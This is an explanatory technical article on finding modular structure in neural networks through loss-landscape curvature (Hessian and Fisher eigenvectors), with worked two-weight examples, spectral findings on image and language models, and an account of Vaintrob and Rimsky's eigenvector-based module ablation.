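# Using loss-landscape curvature to find modular structure in neural network weights

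## Background: loss, curvature and modules

A neural network computes its outputs from its inputs using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from their targets on a set of data. For a fixed set of data, the loss is a function of the weights alone, called the loss landscape. Around a trained network, the loss rises steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. Several methods in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside trained networks, use this uneven curvature to look for modules, which are parts of the network's computation that one can change or remove while the rest keeps working.

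*Decomposing independent generalizations in neural networks*, a write-up of a summer 2023 research project, uses dog-breed classifiers as an illustration. These networks develop one detector for snouts and another for ears. Either detector alone helps identify the breed, so the two are plausibly separate modules working in parallel. Someone who knew which weights implemented each module could break one and the other would still work.

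### The loss near a minimum

Write θ for the list of N weights, θ* for their trained values and δ for a small change to them. Taylor's theorem expands the loss around θ* as

L(θ* + δ) = L(θ*) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ + terms of third order and higher.

Here g is the gradient, the list of first derivatives of the loss. H is the Hessian, an N × N matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the second derivative ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ. At a minimum the gradient has to be zero. If it were not, the step δ = −εg would change the loss by about −ε|g|², and for small enough ε this drop outweighs the quadratic term, so a lower point would lie right next to the supposed minimum. That leaves

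L(θ* + δ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ δᵀHδ.

Training usually stops before it reaches a true minimum, so the gradient of a real network is small but not zero. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by replacing the training loss with the distance between the changed network's outputs and the original's. This distance is never negative and is zero at δ = 0, so the trained weights are a minimum of it.

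The Hessian is symmetric, so it has N mutually perpendicular eigenvectors. Each eigenvector v satisfies Hv = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. To second order, a step of length t along v raises the loss by ½λt². Any change δ is a sum of steps c₁, …, c_N along the eigenvectors, and it raises the loss by ½(λ₁c₁² + … + λ_N c_N²). There are no cross terms, so the total rise is the sum of the rises from the separate steps. A step of 0.1 along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 100 raises the loss by 0.5, while the same step along one with eigenvalue 0.01 raises it by 0.00005.

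If all the eigenvalues are positive, the landscape near the minimum is bowl-shaped. *Hessian and basin volume*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes the region where the loss is below a threshold T as an ellipsoid whose axes are the eigenvectors. When the loss at the minimum is zero, the half-axis along an eigenvector v with eigenvalue λ has length √(2T/λ), so low curvature means a long axis. The eigenvectors matter more than the eigenvalues for finding modules. Marjankowska, Modugno and Barucca (2026) write in *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* that the eigenvalues measure the size of the curvature, while the eigenvectors identify the parameters that generate it.

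A flat direction has an eigenvalue that is zero or close enough to make no practical difference. Flat directions are a sign of degeneracy, meaning that many weight settings implement the same function. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, trace most of the near-zero eigenvalues to exact or slightly broken symmetries in how the weights encode the function. Zero curvature does not prove that a weight can change without changing the loss. For example, L = w⁴ has a second derivative of zero at its minimum but rises on both sides. Bushnaq and colleagues state the point generally: every direction along which the loss stays constant is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, but the converse can fail because of higher-order terms.

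### The Fisher matrix and its relation to the Hessian

Many networks, language models among them, output a probability p(y | x, θ) for each possible answer y to an input x. One can then ask how much a weight change alters the predictions, whatever it does to the loss. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: draw answers from the original model and average the logarithm of the original probability divided by the changed one. It is zero when the two sets of predictions agree and positive otherwise. For small changes,

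KL(original ‖ changed) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ,

where F is the Fisher matrix. To compute F, take an input, draw an answer from the model's own predictions, form the gradient s of log p(y | x, θ) with respect to the weights, multiply out the N × N matrix ssᵀ, and average over answers and inputs. It follows that δᵀFδ is the average of (s·δ)², the squared rate at which the log-probabilities change along δ. A direction with no Fisher curvature is one along which, to first order, no prediction moves. The expansion also holds at any weights, trained or not, since the KL divergence always has its minimum at δ = 0.

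*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) treats both the Fisher matrix and the Hessian as averages of the loss's second derivatives on individual examples. The difference is that the Fisher matrix uses answers drawn from the model instead of the answers in the data. The two matrices are therefore equal when the model's predicted probabilities match the true frequencies of the answers.

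Another link runs through the chain rule. Let f be the network's outputs before the loss function scores them, and J the matrix of their first derivatives with respect to the weights. The Hessian is then the average, over the data, of

JᵀSJ + Σⱼ rⱼ∇²fⱼ,

where S holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, rⱼ is the first derivative of the loss with respect to output j, and ∇²fⱼ is the matrix of second derivatives of that output with respect to the weights. The term JᵀSJ is the Gauss-Newton part. It uses only first derivatives of the outputs, and for the usual loss functions it never gives negative curvature.

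For squared-error regression and ordinary classification with cross-entropy loss, the Fisher matrix equals the Gauss-Newton part. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025), a tutorial with code, shows that this holds because S does not depend on the correct answer, so it makes no difference whether the answers come from the data or from the model. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, bound the gap to the full Hessian by the size of the residuals rⱼ. If the model fits every example perfectly, the residuals are zero and the Fisher matrix, the Gauss-Newton part and the Hessian are equal.

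The KFAC tutorial works through a two-variable example, the function (1 − x₁)² + α(x₂ − x₁²)². With α = 10, the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix both give a curvature of 82 along x₁ at the minimum (1, 1), where both residuals are zero. At (0, 1), where the fit is poor, the Hessian gives −38 and the Gauss-Newton matrix gives 2, so the two can differ even in sign when the fit is poor. A language model never fits its data perfectly, because the next word of a text is rarely certain, and how well the Fisher matrix approximates the model's Hessian depends on how well calibrated its predictions are.

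The name "Fisher" is often also used for a different matrix, the "empirical Fisher", which uses the gradient for the correct answer in the data instead of answers drawn from the model. Kunstner and colleagues show that the empirical Fisher does not in general capture second-order information, and they warn that using it in place of the Hessian may lead to wrong conclusions. With squared error, for example, it weights each example's contribution by the squared residual, so at a perfect fit it is zero in every direction, however curved the loss is.

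### Why neurons are poor units

Neurons, the units that each take a weighted sum of their inputs and pass it through a simple nonlinear function, are an obvious but imperfect choice for the parts of a network. They tend to fire on many unrelated inputs, as Bushnaq and colleagues note in summarizing much earlier work, and the circuits that researchers have traced in networks often lack a single clear function or a clear boundary. Removing one neuron may thus damage several behaviors at once, and a behavior may survive no matter which single neuron is removed.

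Part of the reason is that a network's features, the properties of the input that it represents, don't have to line up with its neurons. For example, one neuron can hold the sum of two features and another their difference, which preserves all the information but makes each neuron respond to both features. Superposition, the packing of more features or modules into a space than the space has dimensions, makes the problem worse because the features or modules overlap. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three at angles of 120 degrees. Each of the three then has a component of −½ along each of the others, so features stored this way interfere somewhat whenever two of them occur together.

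Earlier work on modularity clustered neurons by the weights that connect them. This method assumes the neuron basis because it assigns each whole neuron to one cluster, even if two modules share that neuron. Some networks can be trained so that the assumption holds. Liu, Gan and Tegmark added a training objective that rewards sparse, modular weights, and on problems with more than one solution they obtained separate groups of neurons that each solved the task and then voted on the answer. *Decomposing independent generalizations in neural networks* takes this result as its guiding example, but expects a split into neurons to make sense "essentially never" in networks trained the ordinary way. It replaces the set of neurons with the subspace spanned by a set of directions in weight space. This approach is basis-agnostic because it does not assume in advance that individual neurons or weights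 are the meaningful units.

We can use curvature to recognize such a subspace because we can compute it separately for different inputs. A module for task A would be a set of directions with high curvature on task A's inputs and little or none on other inputs. In *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, Matena and Raffel (2023) assume that a weight change affects the model's behavior on an example if and only if it disrupts a module which that example uses. The "only if" part is close to a definition, but the "if" part may be false when a network has redundant modules. For example, a network that loses the snout detector might still name the breed from the ears, with hardly any change in its output.

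Bushnaq and colleagues describe the ideal case, in which two modules have separate inputs, outputs and weights, and all the weights that would link them are zero. If those links stay at zero, the loss is a sum L₁(θ₁) + L₂(θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two modules' weights. Every second derivative that mixes a weight from each module is then zero, so the Hessian over the modules' own weights has two separate blocks, one for each module. In a trained network, the modules may correspond to combinations of weights rather than individual weights. The blocks then still exist, but they can't be seen directly in the Hessian over individual weights.

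### Two tasks on two weights

A network with only two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, is enough to show how this happens. Suppose that task A depends only on u = (θ₁ + θ₂)/√2 and task B only on v = (θ₁ − θ₂)/√2. Training has ended at θ₁ = 3 and θ₂ = 1, which is u = 2√2 and v = √2, and near that point the losses are

L_A = ½ · 4 · (u − 2√2)² and L_B = ½ · 1 · (v − √2)².

Taking second derivatives with respect to θ₁ and θ₂ gives the two Hessians:

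```
H_A = | 2   2 |        H_B = |  ½  −½ |
      | 2   2 |              | −½   ½ |
```

The diagonal entries give the curvature along each weight taken alone. Task A has curvature 2 along both weights and task B has curvature ½ along both, so each weight serves both tasks. Ablation, which removes a weight to see which behavior depends on it, confirms this. Setting θ₁ to zero with θ₂ unchanged raises L_A by 9 and L_B by 2.25, and ablating θ₂ also damages both tasks. The network therefore appears to have no separate parts when its weights are examined one at a time.

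The eigenvectors show otherwise. H_A has eigenvalue 4 along (1, 1)/√2 and eigenvalue 0 along (1, −1)/√2. H_B has eigenvalue 0 along (1, 1)/√2 and eigenvalue 1 along (1, −1)/√2. The steep direction of each task is exactly the flat direction of the other. To remove task A, set u to zero and keep v as it is, which moves the weights from (3, 1) to (1, −1). L_A rises by 16 and L_B does not change at all. The tasks were fully separable all along, and only the choice of single weights as units hid it. (The separation is this clean because the two directions are perpendicular; when tasks overlap, a step along one task's steep direction disturbs the other as well.)

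Eigenvectors also depend on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the axes of weight space does not change the directions they represent, but rescaling an axis can. Suppose we record φ = 2θ₂ in place of θ₂. The steepest direction for task A, computed in the new coordinates and translated back, is then proportional to (4, 1) instead of (1, 1), and a step along it now harms task B too. The flat direction of task B still translates back to (1, 1). Real networks allow such rescaling. In a layer of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and output zero otherwise, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it does not change what the network computes. Directions that leave a task unaffected are therefore safer to interpret than directions that hurt it most.

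It also matters that the two tasks had separate Hessians. With both tasks in one dataset, the losses add up and so do the matrices:

```
H_A + H_B = | 2.5  1.5 |
            | 1.5  2.5 |
```

The eigenvectors are still (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues 4 and 1, so in this case the combined Hessian is enough to find the two directions, but not to tell which task each belongs to. If task B also has a curvature of 4, the sum becomes four times the identity matrix. Every direction in the plane is then an eigenvector, so the two tasks' directions can't be recovered from the sum.

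## What the curvature of a trained network looks like

The two-weight network above has a Hessian with four entries. The Hessian of a small language model with 168 million weights has about 2.8 × 10¹⁶ entries, far too many to store, so researchers compute its eigenvectors without storing the matrix. Since 2016 they have used this approach to measure the curvature of many image classifiers and, more recently, language models. They have found many nearly flat directions and a few steep ones, and the steep ones mostly correspond to the classes that the network has to tell apart.

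### Computing eigenvectors without the matrix

The basic operation is the Hessian-vector product Hv, which is the rate at which the gradient changes when the weights move along a direction v. The slope of the loss along v is the number g·v. This number is itself a function of the weights, and its gradient is exactly Hv. Standard software can compute that gradient for the price of a few ordinary ones, using a method that Barak Pearlmutter published in 1994. One can also compare the gradients at two nearby points:

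Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε.

Granziol and Juarev (2026) use this formula in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* because it needs only two ordinary gradient computations, even when the model's weights are spread over many processors. If the step size ε is too large, higher-order terms distort the result, and if it is too small, rounding errors swamp the difference between the two nearly equal gradients. On the language model Pythia-160M, a few large eigenvalues were clearly separated from the rest for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and at 10⁻², the spectrum (the full list of eigenvalues) looked like that of a random matrix.

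The simplest way to get eigenvectors from Hessian-vector products is power iteration, which starts with a random vector v and repeatedly replaces it with Hv, rescaled to length 1. Each multiplication scales v's component along an eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so the component with the largest eigenvalue in absolute value comes to dominate. In the two-task example, the combined Hessian had eigenvalues 4 and 1. The vector (1, 0) has equal components along the two eigenvectors, and after five multiplications their ratio is 1,024 to 1. The same procedure finds the next eigenvector if we remove the component along the first one at every step.

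Power iteration throws away every vector but the latest. The Lanczos method keeps them and learns more from the same number of products:

1. Choose a random direction q₁ of length 1.
2. In round j, compute z = Hqⱼ and record αⱼ = qⱼ·z, the curvature along qⱼ.
3. Subtract from z its components along q₁, …, qⱼ. Record the length βⱼ of the remainder, and divide the remainder by βⱼ to get qⱼ₊₁.
4. After m rounds, build an m × m matrix T with the α's on its diagonal, the β's directly beside the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
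5. Find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of T, which is easy at this size. The eigenvalues of T, called Ritz values, approximate those of H, and the most extreme ones become accurate first. An eigenvector (a₁, …, a_m) of T gives the direction a₁q₁ + … + a_m q_m in weight space.

The same run also gives an estimate of the whole spectrum, because a₁² is roughly the share of all eigenvalues that lie near the corresponding Ritz value. In exact arithmetic, step 3 would need only the last two q's, but with rounding errors the q's gradually stop being perpendicular, and spurious "ghost" copies of eigenvalues appear. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, found that using only the last two q's lost accuracy after about 100 rounds. They ran 1,200 rounds and kept every q, which took about 750 GB for a single checkpoint of a small language model.

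### A bulk near zero and a few outliers

Sagun and Bottou (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, found that most of the Hessian's eigenvalues lie in a bulk near zero, while the edges of the spectrum depend on the data. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, then counted the outliers, the few large eigenvalues outside the bulk. They drew points from k clusters in a 100-dimensional space and trained networks with two hidden layers of 30 neurons to identify each point's cluster. The networks had 4,022 to 5,510 weights, few enough to compute the exact Hessian.

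The number of outliers was close to the number of clusters, but it depended on where one drew the line. These are the counts for ReLU networks trained by plain gradient descent, with three ways of choosing the cutoff:

| Clusters | Cutoff at largest gap | Cutoff at largest ratio | Cutoff chosen by eye (0.003) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 10 | 11 | 12 | 10 |
| 20 | 4 | 21 | 21 |
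| 50 | 50 | 51 | 49 |

Networks with a different nonlinearity, tanh, didn't fit the pattern. Placing the cutoff at the largest gap gave 2 or 3 outliers for anything from 2 to 20 clusters, and Sagun and colleagues list no cutoffs chosen by eye for these networks.

They explain both the bulk and the outliers of the spectrum with the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian. For a network with a single output, each training example adds one outer product to this part, so with n examples and N weights, at least N − n of its eigenvalues are zero. If the examples within a class also have nearly the same gradients, only about one direction per class has large curvature. Extra weights should then add to the bulk without changing the outliers. To check this, they trained networks with 10, 30, 50 and 70 hidden neurons on the same 1,000 handwritten digits, and the top of the spectrum kept its shape. Some negative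 eigenvalues remained after training, but they were orders of magnitude smaller than the outliers.

The size of an eigenvalue is a poor guide to how much a direction matters. Gabdullin (2025), in *The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type*, kept training a small image classifier after its accuracy had levelled off, and the eigenvalues shrank toward zero while accuracy stayed practically the same. This is probably because the second derivatives of the cross-entropy loss shrink as predictions become more confident, which scales down the curvature without removing any part of the computation.

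### Why the outliers follow the classes

Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, finds that the same pattern persists in full-size image classifiers and describes it in more detail. Each training example from class c has one gradient for every possible answer c′, which is the gradient the loss would have if c′ were correct. The Fisher matrix is built from these gradients, so any grouping among them shows up in its eigenvalues.

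With C classes, the account predicts four groups of eigenvalues. The mean of all the gradients produces the single largest outlier. Differences between the class means produce the next C − 1. Within each class, gradients differ by the supposed answer c′, which produces C(C − 1) smaller outliers that often merge into a "mini-bulk". Variation among examples with the same c and c′ produces the main bulk. For ten classes, 1 + 9 + 90 = 100 eigenvalues lie outside the main bulk. Papyan tests the account by subtracting one of these contributions from the matrix and checking that the matching feature disappears from the spectrum.

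*Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (Papyan, 2019) approximates the space of the top eigenvectors by averaging gradients grouped by label, without computing any eigenvectors. This complicates the search for modules in that space, because the grouping comes from labels we already had, even though the directions depend on the network's gradients.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied single layers in *Dissecting Hessian*. For one training example, the Hessian over a layer's weight matrix is exactly M ⊗ xxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and M holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies each entry of M by the matrix xxᵀ. They approximated the average of this product over the data by the product of the two averages, as K-FAC does for the Fisher matrix. Each eigenvector of the approximation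 combines an output direction u with an input direction v, and reshaped to match the weight matrix, it is the rank-1 matrix uvᵀ. The top eigenvectors of the true layer Hessians were close to this form.

Most layers receive their inputs from ReLU neurons, so the inputs are never negative and their mean x̄ is large. The mean contributed about 12 times as much to the average of xxᵀ as the variation around it did. Each top eigenvector is therefore approximately ux̄ᵀ for some vector u. Adding this matrix to the weights changes the layer's output on an input x by u(x̄·x). Since x̄·x is never negative, the output moves in the same direction for practically every input, much as it would if the layer's bias changed. A module that works only on some inputs should behave quite differently.

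The same fact explains why the top eigenvectors of separately trained networks can span similar spaces even if the networks share no mechanisms. Wu and colleagues trained five copies of each of several image classifiers from different random starts. The copies' weights had no obvious similarity, but the spaces of their top eigenvectors overlapped strongly, most of all when the number of eigenvectors equalled the number m of the layer's outputs. At that point the u's cover every output direction in both copies, so the overlap depends only on x̄ and equals the squared cosine of the angle between the two copies' mean inputs. Non-negative vectors tend to have a fairly high cosine. For example, two long lists of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75, which would give an overlap of 0.56 without any learning. The overlap was weaker in networks with batch normalization,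 which removes the mean, and in the early layers of deep networks.

The gap between outliers and bulk also appeared at random initialization. Wu and colleagues prove a version of this for large two-layer networks with random weights and data, where the average of M has a rank of about C − 1. So outliers don't necessarily come from learned mechanisms.

The number of outlier eigenvalues can depend on the decision boundary as well as the number of classes. Sabanayagam, Behrens and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary*, trained a small network on five points on a line, in two classes. The network's predicted class changed at two places along the line, and its Hessian had two outliers. The first eigenvector lined up with the gradients of inputs near one of these places, and the second with those near the other. On a dataset with three classes, ordinary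 training gave two outliers. Training on the same data and correct labels, but starting from weights that fitted random labels, gave a more convoluted boundary and more outliers.

The top directions reflect the function the network has learned, which the labels only partly determine. This makes them more promising for finding modules, because separate sections of a decision boundary might come from separate mechanisms. But these networks had only about 100,000 weights. Also, a decision boundary only describes where the output changes, so two networks can have the same boundary but compute it differently.

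### Language models

A language model is also a classifier, whose classes are the tokens (words and pieces of words) that may come next. Meterez and colleagues trained a transformer language model with 168 million weights and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. When they trained on 1 or 64 text sequences at a time, the spectrum split into a head and a tail near the 8,192nd eigenvalue. The head's eigenvectors lay largely in the unembedding layer, the final layer, which computes each token's score. The head looks like the language-model version of the class outliers.

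With batches of 1,024 sequences, the concentration in the unembedding layer disappeared. Meterez and colleagues attribute this to the training algorithm, Adam, which rescales each weight separately. They included this rescaling in the curvature, and rescaling the axes can change the eigenvectors, as in the two-weight example.

In the tail, the eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton matrix fall off smoothly, with the i-th roughly proportional to 1/i^0.96. The eigenvectors spread over all types of layer in proportion to how many weights each type has. *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* also reports power-law spectra in both image and language models. Modules in the middle layers would most likely be in this tail, where no gap between eigenvalues gives a natural cutoff. The Lanczos method doesn't separate the tail's eigenvectors either. Running it for 1,200 rounds yields 1,200 directions,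 fewer than there are in the head alone, and deep in the tail each direction represents a large group of eigenvectors.

Steep directions can be misleading even when they lie in one small part of the network. The Hessian with Adam's rescaling had large negative eigenvalues, whose eigenvectors lay almost entirely in a single type of weight matrix. Meterez and colleagues suspect the cause is nearly dead neurons, for which Adam divides by a number close to zero. If so, the steepness comes from the rescaling, and we can learn little from it about the model's computation.

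Measurements on larger models are much coarser. Granziol and Juarev ran ten Lanczos iterations on OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights and found very large negative eigenvalues, but they call the plot "only indicative". Ten iterations give only ten eigenvalue estimates (Ritz values), which are too few to count outliers.

Their test of layer-by-layer curvature is more useful here. They multiplied the Hessian of Qwen-0.6B by a random direction and compared each layer's part of the result with the contribution from that layer's own block. The relative error averaged 0.94 and the cosine similarity 0.31. For a random direction, the contributions from a layer's own block and from the other layers should be nearly perpendicular, so the squares of these two numbers should sum to about 1, and they do. Nearly nine tenths of the squared curvature in a layer's rows therefore links it to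 the 27 other layers. On a coding model with 1.3 billion weights they report 1.21 and 0.004, whose squares sum to 1.47, so numerical noise probably inflated that result. If the Qwen figure holds more widely, a method that treats each layer separately may split a module.

### Telling labels from mechanisms

The snout and ear detectors show how a top eigenvector can describe a label and miss the mechanisms behind it. Suppose that a network's score for a breed is w₁a + w₂b, where a is 1 if the snout is visible and b is 1 if the ears are, and 0 otherwise. With the loss ½(score − target)², the Hessians for two kinds of image are

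```
snout and ears: | 1  1 |      snout only: | 1  0 |
                | 1  1 |                  | 0  0 |
```

When every image shows both features, the top eigenvector is (1, 1)/√2. It strengthens both detectors at once, which amounts to "more of this breed", and neither detector is an eigenvector by itself. On images with hidden ears, the curvature is 1 along w₁ and 0 along w₂, so each detector is an eigenvector. Choosing inputs on which only one mechanism is active separates the two, even though the weights and the label stay the same.

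This suggests testing real networks by computing the curvature separately on groups of inputs that share a label but should need different mechanisms. If the top directions depend only on the label, they will be much the same for every group. One should also repeat the calculation on an untrained network and after subtracting the class means, because a direction that appears without training or vanishes after the subtraction can be explained without a learned mechanism. The most direct evidence comes from moving the weights along one of these directions and checking that only one of the two detectors breaks.

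## Breaking one module and keeping another with Hessian eigenvectors

In the summer of 2023, Dmitry Vaintrob and Nina Rimsky trained an image classifier that could reach the right answer in two ways. They then used Hessian eigenvectors to find a change to its weights that broke one way and kept the other working. They describe the project in *Decomposing independent generalizations in neural networks*.

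### A classifier with two cues

The first cue was a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 grayscale images. The second was a random pattern, a 6 × 6 grid of black and white squares enlarged to the size of a digit image. Vaintrob and Rimsky gave the patterns random labels from 0 to 9, so a network has to memorize each pattern's label. They made each training image by averaging a digit and a pattern with the same label, pixel by pixel.

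A network could do well on these images by using only the digits or only the patterns. Their small convolutional network learned to use both. It reached about 95% accuracy on the mixed images. It also exceeded 50% on pure digits and on pure patterns, compared with 10% for guessing, even though it had never been trained on either cue alone.

For the ablation experiments, Vaintrob and Rimsky switched to a modified version of the network, with additional pretraining that made it accurate on the pure datasets as well as the mixed one. They wanted a cleaner signal from the pure images, but the change also makes the result less general. The modified network has to classify digits without patterns, and patterns without digits, so it has to keep the two abilities usable separately, which the original network did not have to do. They report from "some quick observations" that the original network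 behaved in a qualitatively similar way but was harder to interpret, so the clean results below are mainly evidence about the modified network.

### The supervised method

The method is supervised in the sense that it needs separate data for each module. To break the pattern module and keep the digit module, the steps are:

1. Find the top k eigenvectors of the loss Hessian on pure digits. Scale each to length 1 and stack them as the rows of a matrix V, which then has k rows and one column for every weight.
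2. Find a top eigenvector v of the loss Hessian on pure patterns, at the same weights.
3. Multiply V by v. This gives the components of v along the k directions that matter most for digits. Multiplying again by Vᵀ turns the components back into a vector in weight space, VᵀVv, which is the part of v that would disturb the digits.
4. Subtract this part from v and move the weights by

   Δθ = t(I − VᵀV)v,

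   where the number t sets the size of the step.
5. Measure the loss on digits, patterns and mixed images for a range of values of t.

As the weights moved, the loss was highest on the data that Vaintrob and Rimsky wanted to damage and lowest on the data they wanted to preserve, with the mixed images in between. Accuracy followed the opposite order. They could break the patterns and keep the digits, or the reverse, without analyzing what any neuron was doing.

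They computed the eigenvectors with the Lanczos method, using code that Rimsky published in *Recipe: Hessian eigenvector computation for PyTorch models*. The code estimates the Hessian on a chosen number of data batches and returns the eigenvalues with the largest absolute values, which can include strongly negative ones. Eigenvectors with strongly negative eigenvalues do no harm in V, because a step along them would also change the loss on the digits. They would be a bad choice for v, because the loss on the patterns would fall at first. A GitHub snippet by nrimsky contains the same eigenvector calculation but not the ablation.

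The projection in step 4 was already familiar from continual learning, where a network learns tasks in sequence and tends to forget earlier ones. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) protects an old task A by removing from each new update any component along the gradients of the network's outputs on A's examples. The remaining update doesn't change those outputs to first order, so task A's Gauss-Newton curvature along it is zero. Vaintrob and Rimsky protect only the directions of highest curvature, and they use the remaining directions to damage another task the network has already learned instead of teaching it a new one.

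### When two modules overlap

An example with two weights is enough to show what the projection does when modules overlap. Let task A's loss L_A have curvature 1 along a = (1, 0), and task B's loss L_B have curvature 1 along b = (½, √3/2), 60° from a. Each loss is flat perpendicular to its own vector. A small step δ then raises L_A by ½(a·δ)² and L_B by ½(b·δ)².

The obvious way to break B is to move along b. A step of length 1 raises L_B by 0.5, but it also raises L_A by 0.125 because a·b = ½. The projection subtracts ½a from b and leaves (0, √3/2), which points along (0, 1). Moving in this direction costs A nothing, and B's curvature along it is (√3/2)² = 0.75. So protecting A completely costs only a quarter of the curvature that we wanted to use against B. (The projected vector is also shorter than b, with length 0.87. The formula doesn't rescale it, so at the same t the rise in L_B is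 0.56 of what it was along b.)

If the angle between the two directions is φ, the projected direction keeps a fraction sin²φ of B's curvature. At 10° this is only 3%, so a step has to be almost six times as long to do the same damage. A step that long may leave the region where the quadratic approximation holds.

The example also works in reverse. The direction (√3/2, −½) is flat for B, and A's curvature along it is 0.75, so we can damage either task and spare the other even though their steep directions are only 60° apart. The projection works as long as v doesn't lie entirely within the protected subspace, which is nearly always true in a network with many weights. Two random directions in a space of 10,000 weights typically have a cosine of about 0.01, so they are almost perpendicular even without training. Being able to break each task separately is therefore rather weak evidence that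 a network has two independent modules.

Vaintrob and Rimsky make the stronger claim that the two modules are independent, in the sense that no direction in weight space is critical to both. They report verifying this for the top eigenvectors of the digit and pattern losses, but they left the definition and the formulas to a later post, so it is unclear how much overlap their test would have allowed. Some overlap would be expected, because the two datasets share the same ten classes and top eigenvectors tend to follow the classes. A measurement showing very little overlap would therefore be informative.

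A hard projection treats the k-th eigenvector as untouchable and the next one as free, even if their eigenvalues are nearly the same. *CBD* (2026), a method for making language models forget selected material, uses a more gradual rule. It looks for directions δ with a large value of

δᵀF_B δ / δᵀ(F_A + λI)δ,

where F_B is the Fisher matrix on the data to forget and F_A the one on the data to retain. The solutions are called generalized eigenvectors, and they give the most change on the forget side per unit of cost on the retain side. The damping term λ is there because an estimate of F_A from a limited sample has directions with almost no curvature, which would make the ratio explode. In the 60° example with λ = 1, the best direction lies at 74° instead of 90°. It keeps 94% of B's curvature and gives A a curvature of 0.08. As λ shrinks to zero, the direction approaches (0, 1), the one that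 the projection gives.

### Why the combined Hessian cannot simply be split

Without separate datasets for the two modules, one might hope to compute a single Hessian on all the data and sort its eigenvectors into two groups. Vaintrob and Rimsky write that this is not possible, but they leave the explanation to a later post. The 60° example shows a reason. The two Hessians and their sum are

```
H_A = | 1  0 |    H_B = | 0.25  0.43 |    H_A + H_B = | 1.25  0.43 |
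      | 0  0 |          | 0.43  0.75 |                | 0.43  0.75 |
```

The eigenvalues of the sum are 1.5 and 0.5. The top eigenvector lies at 30°, halfway between a and b, and each task has curvature 0.75 along it. The other eigenvector lies at 120°, and each task has curvature 0.25 along it. A step along either eigenvector therefore harms both tasks equally.

No other analysis of the combined Hessian can fix this, because the matrix doesn't determine which modules a network has. Suppose a network had one task with curvature 1.5 at 30° and another with curvature 0.5 at 120°. Its combined Hessian would be identical to the one above, and the eigenvectors would match its modules exactly, even though they don't match the modules in our network.

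If two tasks are perpendicular and have equal curvature, their summed Hessian has no preferred direction, as in the earlier two-weight example. Nearly equal curvatures are almost as much of a problem. A Hessian with 1.01 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has its eigenvectors along the two axes, but if a small sampling error adds 0.05 to each off-diagonal entry, the eigenvectors turn by 42°.

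Mixed images, like the dog pictures that show both snout and ears, can give the Hessian a top eigenvector that strengthens both modules at once. Separating the modules then takes information that the Hessian of the mixed loss doesn't contain. That information could come from additional data or from the shape of the loss further from the minimum.

### Searching with less supervision

Vaintrob and Rimsky also tried a semi-supervised variant, for when data is available for only one of the modules. They broke the module they knew, the patterns, to access the one they treated as unknown, the digits. They report that this worked reasonably well, though not as well as the supervised method.

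The fully unsupervised version starts with neither dataset. They demonstrated it on modular addition, a task in which a network has to compute the remainder of a + b after division by a prime p. For example, 5 + 4 gives 2 when p = 7. Networks trained on this task learn to place the numbers on circles. In a circle with frequency f, the number k sits at the angle 2πfk/p, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. The network gives each possible answer c a score that behaves roughly like

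cos(2πf(a + b − c)/p),

which is highest only at the correct answer. A single frequency is enough to solve the task, but networks usually learn several and add up the scores. Each frequency is a Fourier circuit that could work on its own, much like the digit and pattern modules. Researchers can check for these circuits directly by plotting the network's internal representation of the numbers in the plane that belongs to each frequency. An intact circuit appears as a circle.

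In *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, a hackathon project from later that year, the same two researchers found between 4 and 7 circuits in each network they trained with their largest prime. They also explain that Hessian eigenvalues are a poor guide to the complexity of such networks, because neither of two ways to count critical directions gives the size of one circuit. If a direction counts as harmless whenever at least one circuit survives, then breaking any single circuit is harmless and the network seems to have no critical directions. If every circuit has to survive, the number of critical directions grows with the number of circuits.

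To separate the circuits, Vaintrob and Rimsky built a "sphere search", a second neural network on top of the first. It pushes the weights out of the minimum along certain Hessian eigenvectors. After 10 units of deformation, the four circuits in their plots still looked like circles. After 15 units, only one had broken. They write that at this point they could extract the directions that leave the broken circuit unaffected. Pushing further would damage the same circuit more, until the network settled into another stable configuration.

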